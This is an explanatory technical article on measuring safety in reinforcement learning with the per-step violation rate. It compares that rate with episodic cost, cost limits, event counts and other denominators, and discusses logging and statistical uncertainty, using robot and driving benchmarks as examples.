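# Measuring safety in reinforcement learning by unsafe states per step, and comparing agents by it

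## What the rate of unsafe steps measures and why it is used

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid certain situations, both while it learns and afterwards. A common measure for comparing agents on this requirement is the per-step violation rate, written ρ, which is the number of unsafe steps divided by the total number of steps.

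In a simple example, a robot has to cross a room to reach a door. Painted circles on the floor mark danger areas, but the robot can drive through them because they are only paint. The *state* at any moment consists of the robot's position and speed and the locations of the circles and the door. In each *step*, the agent (here the robot) acts, and the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, a number that is higher when the robot has moved towards the door. An *episode* is a run of steps from a start state until the environment resets, and its length, T, is the number of steps in it. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode. The agent's *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the average over all the ways an episode can turn out.

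Nothing in that reward depends on the circles. If the shortest path runs through one, a well-trained robot will take it.

### Why safety gets its own signal

A designer can discourage unsafe steps by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each one, but the right penalty is hard to choose. Suppose the robot has two routes. The direct route earns a return of 10 and includes four unsafe steps, while the detour earns 8 and includes none. With a penalty p per unsafe step, the direct route is worth 10 − 4p, so training produces the direct route if p is below 0.5 and the detour if p is above it. A designer who guesses 0.4 therefore gets four unsafe steps in every episode, and one who guesses 0.6 gets none. The threshold depends on what the two routes earn, which nobody knows before training in a real task.

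Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) make this objection in general form in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that no formula turns a desired level of safety into the right penalty in a way that a designer could check before running the algorithm. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. They add that a fixed penalty does not require safety during training, even if the final policy is safe. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that accompanied their paper, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. In the post's alternative, the designer chooses the acceptable collision rate and the training algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

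Hence the separate signal. Each step carries a *cost* c, which is 1 if the step is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The sum of the costs in an episode is the episodic cost, C. The designer sets a cost limit d, and the agent's problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d,$$

where π is the policy and r the reward. In words: earn the highest expected return among the policies whose expected episodic cost is at most d. The formal name for this setting is a constrained Markov decision process. A limit suits safety better than a second quantity to minimise without end, in the view of Ray and colleagues, because safety requirements usually have a point past which further reductions no longer make the system meaningfully safer.

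When d = 1 in the room, the best policy takes the direct route in a quarter of episodes and the detour in the rest, for an expected cost of 1 and an expected return of 8.5. No fixed penalty makes that policy the only optimum. At p = 0.5 both routes are worth 8, so every mixture of them is too, and at any other p one of the pure routes is best. This is a known difference between constraints and penalties. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple problem in which no weighted sum of rewards can induce the desired policy, and the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a similar example with only two states.

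The constraint limits the average cost over episodes, so single episodes can go far over the limit, as the quarter-and-three-quarters policy also shows. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a policy has zero cost in 90 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well below a limit of 25.

Papers differ on how to add up the costs. Two benchmarks, *CRAX* (2026) and *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), state the constraint with discounting, which multiplies the cost at step t by γ^t for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe step 500 steps into an episode has less than one per cent of the weight of an unsafe step at the start. Ray and colleagues evaluate agents with the plain sum, which is also needed to calculate a violation rate. For a 0/1 cost, this sum is the number of unsafe steps.

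An older objection to this approach is that somebody still has to write the cost function, and a badly written one can give an unsafe agent a clean record. Ray and colleagues accept that the cost function must be specified, but reply that methods for learning reward functions from human data can learn cost functions too. They also conjecture that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" carries over between tasks better than a reward for assembling widgets does, and leave the transfer experiments to later work. Still, if the designer forgets to mark a dangerous area, no statistic computed from the cost will include it.

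### The rate on a short log

For a log of N episodes, with lengths T₁ … T_N and episodic costs C₁ … C_N, the per-step violation rate is

$$\rho = \frac{C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_N}{T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_N}.$$

Here are four crossings of the room:

| Episode | Steps | Unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 200 | 4 |
| 4 | 60 | 0 |
| All | 400 | 8 |

The total count of unsafe steps is 8, and the mean episodic cost is 8/4 = 2. Two of the four episodes, or 50%, contain a violation. The rate of unsafe steps is ρ = 8/400 = 0.02, so the robot spent one step in fifty inside a circle. All four numbers are correct summaries of the same log, but a change to the log can affect each one differently.

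| Measure | Log as above | Same log recorded twice | 100 safe steps added to each episode | All 8 unsafe steps in episode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total unsafe steps | 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Mean episodic cost | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of episodes with a violation | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| ρ | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Recording for twice as long doubles the total but doesn't change the other three measures, which is the main reason to use them. Moving the violations into one episode changes only the share. The column with added safe steps matters most. If the robot idles for 100 steps by the door after each crossing, it still enters the same circles for the same number of steps, but ρ halves because it is a fraction of time. Measuring the risk per crossing or per metre driven requires a different denominator.

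The ratio goes by several names. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) defines a "Total Cost Rate", the sum of all cost signals divided by the total number of training steps. It also defines an "Episodic Cost Rate" for a single episode, which would be 0.10 for the first crossing in the log and 0.02 for the third. *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* (2023) calls the Total Cost Rate "Cost Regret" and describes it as the total violations accumulated in training, which is only the numerator. It therefore helps to check the formula before comparing figures across papers.

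### Safety Gym and the case for a rate

The measure became a standard with Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments that OpenAI released in November 2019 with a paper by Ray and colleagues. The suite has 18 environments with unsafe elements, in which one of three robots must reach goals, press buttons or push a box through a cluttered space. The layout changes randomly each episode, so an agent cannot memorise one safe path. The painted circles in the room example are the suite's "hazards". By default, the cost is 1 on an unsafe step and 0 on any other.

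At the time, researchers had no agreed way to compare methods on safety during training. Ray and colleagues describe two approaches in earlier papers. Some papers (Achiam and colleagues in 2017, Chow and colleagues in 2018 and 2019) plotted expected cost over the course of training and compared the curves by eye, preferring the method with fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. Others (Saunders and colleagues in 2017, Pham and colleagues and Dalal and colleagues in 2018) counted how often the agent entered an undesired state throughout training. Ray and colleagues preferred the second approach. In their view, the relevant quantity is regret, the harm that accumulates while the agent learns, and a measure of it should include all of the agent's experience, not just separate test episodes.

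Their protocol measures average return per episode, average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the total number of steps since training began. The first two describe the policy at a given point in training, while the cost rate covers the whole run.

Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), for example, in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, trained two agents to move one simulated robot under a speed limit, with a cost for exceeding it and a cost limit of d = 25. The mean episodic cost was 53.1 at 700,000 steps and 82.9 at 800,000, though with a wide spread between the three training runs. After a million steps it was 17.4, so the method passes if judged by its final policy. But Shmueli and Shperberg do not claim safer learning on this task, because over those first million steps their method accumulated more cost above the limit than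 an older baseline did.

Ray and colleagues call their choice of a rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial" and give several reasons for it. A lower rate, they write, means that fewer unsafe things happened. The rate is also more intuitive than the total and allows informative comparisons between training runs of different lengths. They prefer it to measures that count only cost above the limit, because equal sums of cost typically correspond to equal amounts of risk. Their objection to those measures is sound, since with a limit of d = 25, an agent that incurs a cost of 24 in every episode has zero excess, the same as an agent that never enters a danger area.

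A lower rate means fewer unsafe events only if the two runs have the same number of steps. Ray and colleagues concede that the comparison is imperfect for runs of very unequal length, because a much longer run can "average away" bad behaviour early in training. Suppose one run stops after a million steps, 50,000 of them unsafe, so that ρ = 0.05. A second run goes exactly the same way for the first million steps, then continues for nine million more at a rate of 0.01. It ends with 140,000 unsafe steps in ten million, so that ρ = 0.014. The longer run has nearly three times as many unsafe steps, but its rate is less than a third as high.

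Agents are often trained for different numbers of steps. On the speed-limit tasks, Shmueli and Shperberg ran their own method for one million steps and the baselines for ten million. They report the baselines at both points so that readers can compare the methods at equal budgets. Anyone comparing training-time rates should likewise cut the longer log to the length of the shorter one.

The other weakness that Ray and colleagues admit is that the rate does not reflect oscillation. A run whose episodes alternate between costs of 0 and 50 has the same rate as a run with a steady cost of 25 per episode, although the unstable run is clearly less desirable. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) raise a similar objection to the expected episodic cost, which does not show how the costs accrue, and propose a metric based on consecutive unsafe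 steps.

### From the rate to the cost limit

The last argument of Ray and colleagues for the rate is its simple relation to the constraint. Divide the numerator and the denominator of ρ by the number of episodes N. The numerator becomes the mean episodic cost and the denominator the mean episode length:

$$\rho = \frac{\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i C_i}{\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i T_i} = \frac{\bar C}{\bar T}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \bar C = \rho\,\bar T.$$

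The mean episodic cost is therefore within the limit if and only if ρ T̄ ≤ d. In the log above, this cost is 0.02 × 100 = 2, as found earlier.

In the Safety Gym experiments, d was 25 and every episode lasted 1,000 steps, so the permitted rate was 25/1,000 = 0.025. Ray and colleagues trained the two simpler robots for ten million steps, which allows 250,000 unsafe steps at that rate. The condition applies to the average over all episodes in a run, so a run can exceed the rate in its first half and still satisfy the condition if the second half has few enough unsafe steps.

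If d stays at 25 but the mean episode length falls to 100 steps, the permitted rate rises to 0.25, and a robot that spends every fourth step in a danger area is within the limit. If the mean length is 25 steps or fewer, even a robot that is unsafe on every step is within the limit. Without the episode length, a reader can therefore learn very little from a cost limit about how safe an agent's behaviour is from step to step.

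Much current work judges safety by episodic cost alone. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), which studies agents that learn from recorded data, follows the standard protocol of its benchmark. Under this protocol, a policy counts as safe if its mean episodic cost divided by the limit is at most 1. The limit is 10 or 5, depending on the set of tasks. By the identity, this ratio equals ρ T̄/d.

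If every episode has the same length, ρ is the mean episodic cost divided by a constant, so the two measures rank any set of agents identically. This is the case in Safety Gym, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps. The measures can disagree in the many tasks that end early when the agent succeeds or crashes. *NFQ2.0* (2025), a study of a controller that learns to balance a pole on a moving cart, reports cost per step because an episode that ended at once in a crash could have a similar total cost to a full-length episode of poor control. The cost there measures control quality rather than safety, but episode length affects the total in the same way.

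However, dividing by steps does not settle which agent is safer, because the violation rate and the episodic cost can rank two agents differently. Suppose robot A averages 100 steps per crossing, 10 of them unsafe, and robot B averages 1,000 steps, 20 of them unsafe. Both are within the episodic cost limit of d = 25. Robot A has half the episodic cost of robot B but five times its violation rate (0.10 against 0.02).

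## Deciding what counts as a violation and what to divide by

Robots A and B swap ranks because one measure divides their unsafe steps by episodes and the other by steps. The numerator is also a choice. In the log of room crossings, episodes 1 and 3 have four unsafe steps each, so both have an episodic cost of 4. Suppose the robot spent four steps in a row inside one circle in episode 1, and one step inside each of four separate circles in episode 3. It then entered a danger area once in episode 1 and four times in episode 3.

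### Time, entries or severity

A count of unsafe steps measures time in danger. That suits harms that build up with exposure, such as a motor overheating above a speed limit. In a collision, most of the harm comes with the first contact, so it makes more sense to count entries and treat each unbroken stretch of unsafe steps as one event. In a log with a 0/1 cost, an entry is an unsafe step that follows a safe one, so the number of entries in an episode is

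$$E = \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\,(1 - c_{t-1}), \qquad \text{with } c_0 = 0.$$

The episodic cost C equals E times the average length of a visit. A robot that enters the circles half as often but stays twice as long each time therefore has the same ρ.

This formula overcounts entries at boundaries. If a robot wobbles along the edge of a circle, its steps alternate between unsafe and safe, and the formula counts a new entry every second step. A benchmark therefore needs a re-arming rule, which specifies when a detector may count again after recording an event.

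*RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses distance to decide when to count a new violation. In this benchmark, vision-language models, which take images and text as input, control a delivery robot in a simulated city. The streets have pedestrians, traffic, oil, water and things to trip over. After each action, a detector checks whether the robot overlaps one of these ground hazards. It counts one event when it first finds the robot in a hazard, and doesn't count another until the robot has moved more than 4.5 metres from that spot. A robot that steps off an oil patch and straight back on therefore adds no second event. The detector checks only the robot's position at the end of each action, and one move can cover four metres, so it may miss a hazard that the robot crosses on the way, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

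Collisions in the same benchmark have no re-arming rule. The benchmark measures how much the game engine's running count of contacts rises over each interval, so one sustained contact can add several collisions. This affects the paper's main result. In the hardest setting, the robots averaged 3.31 collisions per episode when the simulator froze while the model was deciding, and 40.68 when the world kept moving, 12.3 times as many. About 84% of the collisions in the moving world happened while the model was deciding. A pedestrian who keeps pushing against a waiting robot could account for many of them, so the number of separate collisions may not have risen by a factor of 12.3. But the share of episodes in which the robot arrived without any safety event also fell, from 19.8% to 0.7%, and repeated counts cannot affect that share.

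*SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) resets its violation monitors based on recovery instead of distance. It tests simulated robot arms on kitchen and tabletop tasks and monitors rules such as keeping a stable grasp until release. A simple monitor for such a rule stays in its failed state after the first violation, so it cannot show whether the arm regains its grip or loses it again. *SAFEMANIP* pairs each rule with a recovery condition that resets the monitor, so the log records every violation and how long it lasted.

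They also ignore brief contacts, because contact signals in a simulator flicker. The default tolerance for forbidden contact is 20 frames, or one second. When the tolerance was raised to 40 frames, the monitor's agreement with a human reviewer on 100 checked cases fell from 100% to 75%. Two agents' event counts are comparable only if the detector used the same thresholds for both.

A graded cost records how bad a violation is. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, give every state s a cost c(s) between 0 and 1 and call the state unsafe if its cost exceeds a threshold τ. Their measure adds up the excess over the threshold in every step of K training episodes:

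$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\{c(s_{k,t})-\tau,\ 0\}.$$

Without the maximum, every step below the threshold would contribute a negative number and cancel some of the excess elsewhere. Suppose τ = 0.5 and an episode has ten steps, nine with a cost of 0.4 and one, a collision, with a cost of 1. The signed sum is 9 × (−0.1) + 0.5 = −0.4, which is better than the 0 for an episode spent exactly at the threshold. A robot could make up for each collision by waiting for five steps at a cost of 0.4. With the maximum, which Xiong and colleagues use, the sum is 0.5. They object to the usual constraint on expected episodic cost because it likewise lets low-cost steps offset a very large cost at a single step. A signed sum suits a budget such as energy, where a saving at one time does make up for an excess at another.

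If the cost is 0/1 and τ is 0, the measure is the number of unsafe steps, the numerator of ρ. With a graded cost, it mixes mild and severe violations, so ten steps with an excess of 0.05 add as much as one step with an excess of 0.5. The number of unsafe steps is therefore worth reporting too.

Noise also makes violations harder to measure. Xiong and colleagues define the violation by the true cost, although their agent observes that cost with random error. A log from real sensors contains only the noisy values. In a state exactly at the threshold, the true excess is 0, but normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ makes the measured excess average about 0.4σ, because the maximum keeps positive errors and replaces negative ones with 0.

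### Steps, seconds, metres and other denominators

| Divide by | What the ratio measures | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Share of steps that are unsafe, or events per decision | Idle steps lower it; events per step also depend on how often the agent acts |
| Seconds | Share of time in danger, or events per hour | Idle time lowers it |
| Distance | Events per metre travelled | Driving in circles lowers it; a robot that stands still has no defined rate |
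| Episodes | Harm per attempt | Long episodes leave more time for violations than short ones |
| Hazardous encounters | How badly the agent handles a hazard once it arises | An agent that avoids hazards gets no credit for it |
| Completed tasks | Harm per unit of useful work | An agent that completes nothing has no defined rate |

How often an agent acts is easy to overlook. Suppose a robot runs for 100 seconds, collides once and spends 5 seconds in a danger area. It follows the same path whether its controller acts 10 or 50 times a second.

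| | 10 steps a second | 50 steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| Total steps | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Steps in the danger area | 50 | 250 |
| Share of steps in the danger area | 5% | 5% |
| Collisions per step | 1 per 1,000 | 1 per 5,000 |
| Collisions per 100 seconds | 1 | 1 |

The faster controller appears five times safer in collisions per step, although the robot moves in the same way. The share of steps in danger stays at 5% because the number of unsafe steps and the total number of steps both grow with the control frequency. Time in danger can therefore be measured as a share of steps or of seconds, but event counts should be divided by something that does not depend on the controller, such as seconds or metres. The same problem affects ρ if the cost function marks each collision with a single unsafe step.

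Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by recording both of their simulators at 20 frames a second, so every frame lasts 50 milliseconds. In the city benchmark, a step is one decision and the action that follows it, and its duration varies with the model. When Xu and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Anthropic's model Fable from medium to a higher setting, its average response time rose from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds. Comparing these two settings by collisions per step would treat a step of several seconds as equal to one of almost a minute.

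Changing the denominator can also change how a set of agents ranks. Xu and colleagues compared five policies on 16 delivery tasks, each run with two seeds. One was a small vision-language model that followed written instructions. Two were trained by behaviour cloning to imitate an expert's recorded actions; one always took the highest-scoring action, and the other sampled actions according to their probabilities. The last two were trained by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data, and only one of them had data that included the learned policy's own driving. All five had the same three-second delay per decision. Xu and colleagues report the first three columns below, and the last is the second multiplied by the third.

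| Policy | Collisions per episode | Collisions per 100 m | Metres per decision | Collisions per 100 decisions (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed model | 9.16 | 17.8 | 0.62 | 11 |
| Cloning, highest score | 7.19 | 13.3 | 0.90 | 12 |
| Cloning, random draw | 5.28 | 6.7 | 2.08 | 14 |
| Offline learning, expert data | 2.81 | 3.7 | 3.25 | 12 |
| Offline learning, expert and own data | 1.59 | 2.0 | 2.94 | 6 |

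The instructed model has the most collisions per episode and per 100 metres, but the second-fewest per decision, because it advances only 0.62 metres per decision and so its collisions are spread over many decisions. Distance is the better denominator for a delivery robot, which has to cover a given route. Xu and colleagues measure distance as progress along the route, so a robot can't lower its collision rate by driving in circles.

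### Dividing by hazardous encounters

Steps, seconds and metres all include stretches in which there was no hazard nearby. Huang and colleagues divide by what they call triggered events. A trigger occurs when a safety rule starts to apply, for instance when the arm grasps or releases an object, and the arm then either fulfils the rule or breaks it. Let N be the number of triggers over all episodes, V the number of violations and U the number of steps in violation. The per-trigger measures are

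$$\frac{V}{N}\ \text{(violations per trigger)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{U}{N}\ \text{(exposure per trigger)}.$$

Their per-episode measures include the share of episodes with at least one violation and exposure per episode, the share of each episode's steps spent in violation, averaged over episodes.

They applied these measures to seven policies built on large pretrained models, with 50 episodes per task. All seven ran on the 40 tabletop tasks in the LIBERO suite, and five also ran on the 50 kitchen tasks in RoboCasa365.

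In the kitchens, which hazard looks worst depends on the measure. The collision rules triggered 8.3 to 18.8 times per episode, depending on the policy, while the rules on releasing objects triggered only 1.5 to 2.2 times. Collisions therefore have the highest raw count, but per trigger they are about as risky as unstable releases. Cross-contamination, in which the arm touches something clean after raw food, ranks highest by duration because the violation lasts until the arm is sanitised. It has between 1.15 and 1.96 violations per trigger, so V/N can exceed 1 and is not a probability.

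On RoboCasa365, 12% of episodes contained a violation on atomic tasks, which consist of a single skill, compared with 60% on long-horizon tasks, which chain many skills. Violations per trigger also rose, from about 0.03 to about 0.075, so the policies became less reliable at each encounter. This could not be inferred from the share of episodes with a violation alone, because longer tasks contain more triggers. If every trigger carried an independent 3% risk, an episode with 4 triggers would contain a violation 11% of the time, and one with 30 triggers 60% of the time.

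Exposure per trigger went the other way. It fell as tasks got longer, while exposure per episode did not. The explanation that Huang and colleagues give is the growing denominator, which a made-up example makes clearer:

| | Short task | Long task |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 200 | 1,000 |
| Triggers | 5 | 25 |
| Steps in violation | 4 | 20 |
| Exposure per episode | 2% | 2% |
| Exposure per trigger, as a share of the episode | 0.4% | 0.08% |
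| Exposure per trigger, in steps | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The long task is five short ones in a row, and the arm behaves the same way throughout. The exposure per episode stays at 2%, but dividing it by 25 triggers instead of 5 makes safety appear to improve fivefold. Huang and colleagues define the per-trigger measure in steps but plot it as a percentage of the episode, so the plotted value can fall because episodes are longer, even if violations last just as long.

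A weakness of using triggers as the denominator is that the agent's behaviour affects how many there are. Failed episodes had more triggers than successful ones of similar complexity, because a struggling arm grasps again and bumps into things. For collisions, the trigger is a sustained unwanted contact, so an arm that learns to keep its distance reduces both V and N.

The choice of denominator matters when comparing three versions of one policy, GR00T N1.5, that differ only in their training and have success rates from 17.8% to 54.7%. All three had between 0.049 and 0.055 violations per trigger, so by that measure the most capable version is no safer than the least capable one. But over the same set of tasks, the most capable version had 26% fewer triggers and therefore 26% fewer violations, which is a real improvement for anyone sharing a kitchen with the robot.

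The combined rate also hides changes that offset each other. Two categories, collisions and the conditions for starting an action, account for 88% of all triggers in this comparison. Among the rest, violations of the grasp rules fell from 0.044 to 0.025 per trigger with better training, while violations of the containment rules, such as spills, rose from 0.038 to 0.082.

Dividing violations by triggers may not change the ranking. In both suites, the policies rank in the same order by violations per trigger as by the share of episodes with a violation.

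### Which steps enter the count

Ray and colleagues count every step since training began, to include the harm done while the agent learns. Counting over separate test episodes of the final policy instead estimates how the trained agent will behave.

An agent's violation per step can approach zero while its total violation keeps rising, as a mathematical result by Xiong and colleagues shows. Their agent starts without knowing which states are unsafe, so it cannot avoid all violations. They prove that, with high probability, its total violation grows roughly no faster than the square root of the number of training steps, apart from a fixed amount at the start. If the total grows at exactly that pace, quadrupling the number of steps doubles the total and halves the violation per step. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the square root in general. However, if every unsafe state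 is above the threshold by a clear margin, the bound on the total hardly depends on the length of training.

Exploration noise also makes the two counts differ. During training, many algorithms randomly vary the agent's actions so that it tries new ones. Suppose a robot drives beside a danger area for 100 steps per episode, takes a random action in one step out of ten, and half of those actions put it inside the area for one step. It averages 5 unsafe steps per episode, a rate of 0.05. Without the noise, the same policy never enters the area, so its rate is 0. The rate to report is 0.05 for training and 0 for a robot that will run without noise. Comparing one agent's noisy training episodes with another's noise-free tests would mostly measure the noise.

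Removing randomness from action selection can make an agent less safe. The two cloned policies in the delivery experiment use the same trained network. When it drew its actions at random, it had 6.7 collisions per 100 metres and completed 87.5% of its tasks. When it always took the highest-scoring action, it had 13.3 collisions per 100 metres and completed 34.4%. At crossings with signals, it scored waiting slightly higher than moving, so in some episodes it waited indefinitely. An agent that will draw its actions at random when deployed should be tested that way.

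### One name, several formulas

"Cost rate", "total cost rate" and "cost regret" can all mean ρ over a training run, but "violation rate" has no single meaning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a technique from control engineering to adjust the penalty for unsafe behaviour during training. It uses "violation rate" for the share of training episodes whose cost exceeds the limit, which is 25 in its experiments.

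A policy with 20 unsafe steps in every 1,000-step episode has a per-step violation rate of 2%. The share of its episodes with any violation is 100%. Zhang and colleagues count only episodes that exceed the limit of 25, so by their definition its violation rate is 0%.

| Name | Where | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Cost rate | Ray and colleagues | Total cost ÷ total steps since training began |
| Total Cost Rate | *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* | The same |
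| Cost Regret | *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* | The same |
| Violation rate | Zhang and colleagues | Training episodes with C > d ÷ all training episodes |
| Safety violation rate | Huang and colleagues | Episodes with at least one violation ÷ all episodes |
| Unsafe-state exposure rate | Huang and colleagues | Unsafe steps ÷ steps in each episode, averaged over episodes |
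| Step-wise violation | Xiong and colleagues | Sum of the excess over the threshold, with no denominator |

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a task in which a simulated racing car has to reach a goal. They report a violation rate of 47.08%, compared with 80.87% for a standard way of adjusting the penalty. The average episodic cost was 30.12, compared with 54.24. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, as in Safety Gym, these costs correspond to ρ values of about 0.030 and 0.054. A reader who mistook 47.08% for a share of steps would then overestimate the time in danger more than fifteenfold.

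A paper's formula may not match its published numbers. Zhang and colleagues define "violation magnitude" as the average excess over the limit among the episodes that exceed it. For one baseline on the racing task, they report a violation rate of 87.33%, a magnitude of 37.36 and an average cost of 61.53. Since the limit is 25, the average excess over all episodes must be at least 61.53 − 25 = 36.53, but their definition gives only 0.8733 × 37.36 = 32.6. The reported magnitude is consistent with dividing by all episodes instead of only those over the limit.

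## Calculating the rate and its uncertainty from logged episodes

Anyone with the logs behind Zhang and colleagues' racing results could find out in a minute which episodes they divided by. Readers of the paper can only work backwards from the averages. To let others recompute a violation rate, a log needs these fields:

| Field | Log it for each | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Step | Adding up C, counting entries, trying another threshold |
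| Regime | Step | Separate rates for, say, light and dense traffic |
| Length T | Episode | The denominator |
| Reason for ending | Episode | Telling termination from truncation, and both from an episode still running when the log stops |
| Training run and seed | Episode | Grouping the episodes that share a policy |
| Saved policy and scenario | Episode | Checking what ran, and whether two agents met the same layout |

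A graded cost should go into the log as it is, because a 0/1 flag fixes the threshold for good.

Getting the last two rows wrong can change a result. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested whether scores from a pretrained image-and-text model could make simulated driving agents safer. One training run had saved only its initial, untrained policy. Including that run would have raised its group's mean episodic cost from 21.6 to 117.1.

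Tetteh and Fleming also found faults in how their driving simulator handled scenarios. It divides each scenario number by the size of the training pool, 10,000, and uses the remainder. The test scenarios 10000 to 10049 were therefore scenarios 0 to 49 of that pool, so they make no claim about unfamiliar roads. The simulator also drew new traffic at every reset and carried over state from one episode to the next. After they kept the traffic fixed and started a fresh simulator for each episode, repeated episodes gave identical results.

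A seed number doesn't fully identify a training run either. On a racing task, Tetteh and Fleming trained the same configuration twice with the same five seeds. For seed 456, the mean episodic cost near the end of training was 32.6 in one set and 12.1 in the other, one above the limit of 25 and one below it. Each run therefore needs its own identifier in the log.

### Weighting steps or weighting episodes

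The per-step violation rate pools the steps of all N logged episodes. An analyst can instead calculate a rate for each episode and average those:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{C_i}{T_i} \quad\text{(episode average)}.$$

Suppose one episode has 10 unsafe steps in 1,000 and another has 5 in 10. The pooled rate is 15/1,010 = 0.0149. The average of the two episodes' rates is (0.01 + 0.5)/2 = 0.255, which is about 17 times as high.

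Pooling gives each step the same weight, so the long episode gets 99% of the total. Averaging gives each episode the same weight, so a step in the short episode counts 100 times as much as a step in the long one. The gap between the two has an exact form:

$$\hat\rho - \bar r = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(T_i,\ C_i/T_i)}{\bar T},$$

where ρ̂ is the pooled rate from the log and the covariance is that of the logged episodes. The two estimates agree if all episodes have the same length, or if length and violation rate are uncorrelated. If crashes end episodes early, the short episodes tend to have the high rates, and the episode average comes out above the pooled rate.

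*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* reports both versions, an Episodic Cost Rate calculated within an episode and a pooled Total Cost Rate. For one method on the paper's speed-limit task, the episodic rate was 27.17% and the total rate was 8.01%. The difference in weighting may explain little of that gap, since the episodic rate covers test episodes of the trained policy and the total rate covers all of training.

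Published averages are enough to calculate a pooled rate if each covers the same number of episodes. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) calculates a recommendation agent's reward per step for each seed by dividing the sum of 25 average returns by the sum of the matching average lengths. Every average covers 100 episodes, so the result equals total reward divided by total steps. If the numbers of episodes differed, each average would first have to be multiplied by the number of episodes it covers.

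### What each estimate converges to

If the policy is fixed and episodes are independent draws from one distribution, the mean number of unsafe states per episode approaches E[C] and the mean episode length approaches E[T] as the number of complete episodes grows. The pooled rate therefore approaches E[C]/E[T].

Many logs stop after a set number of steps, often in the middle of an episode, which makes the number of episodes random too. The renewal-reward theorem, a standard result in probability, covers this case. Let N(n) be the number of episodes that finish by step n, and S(n) the number of unsafe steps up to then. Apart from the unfinished episode, whose share of the log shrinks to nothing,

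$$\frac{S(n)}{n} \approx \frac{N(n)}{n}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i\le N(n)} C_i}{N(n)} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[T]}\cdot \mathbb{E}[C].$$

The first factor is the number of episodes per step, and the second is the average cost per episode. The result holds if both expectations are finite. In a short log, it is better to include the unfinished episode's steps in both sums. Long episodes are more likely to be running when the log stops, so dropping unfinished episodes removes too many long ones.

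The episode average converges to E[C/T] instead, and more data will not remove the difference between it and the pooled rate. If half of all episodes are like the long one above and half are like the short one, the pooled rate converges to 7.5/505 = 0.0149 and the episode average to 0.255.

The pooled rate is the share of its total operating time that the agent spends in unsafe states, which is usually what an operator who runs a robot all day wants to know. The episode average is the probability that the agent is in an unsafe state at a random step of a randomly chosen episode. It suits cases where each episode is a different passenger's trip and every passenger should count equally. Neither gives the expected number of unsafe steps per episode, which is E[C], or 7.5 here.

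The theorem doesn't apply while an agent is still learning, because its policy changes from episode to episode. The pooled rate is then exact for that training run, but estimating how much it varies between runs requires multiple runs, each counted as one observation.

### Why a hundred thousand steps can be a small sample

Steps within an episode are not independent, because a robot inside a danger area at one step is probably still there at the next. The standard error of the rate, which is the typical size of its random error, therefore can't be calculated as √(ρ(1 − ρ)/n), which assumes n independent steps. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* describes a policy with no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. If each episode lasts 1,000 steps, the rate is 0.01. The formula for independent steps gives a standard error of 0.0003, but treating each episode as one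 observation gives 0.0030, nearly ten times as much. These 100,000 steps estimate the rate about as precisely as 1,100 independent steps would.

When lengths vary, the rate is a ratio of two random quantities, and its approximate variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\rho) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\bar T^{2}}\cdot\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(C_i - \hat\rho\,T_i\big)^2 .$$

The term in brackets is the number of unsafe steps in an episode minus the number expected from its length. For the four room crossings, ρ is 0.02 and these differences are 3.2, −2, 0 and −1.2. Their squares add up to 15.68, so the variance is (15.68/3)/(4 × 100²), or 0.00013, and the standard error is 0.011. The formula for independent steps gives a standard error of 0.007. Four episodes are far too few for the approximation to be reliable, but the calculation is the same for larger samples.

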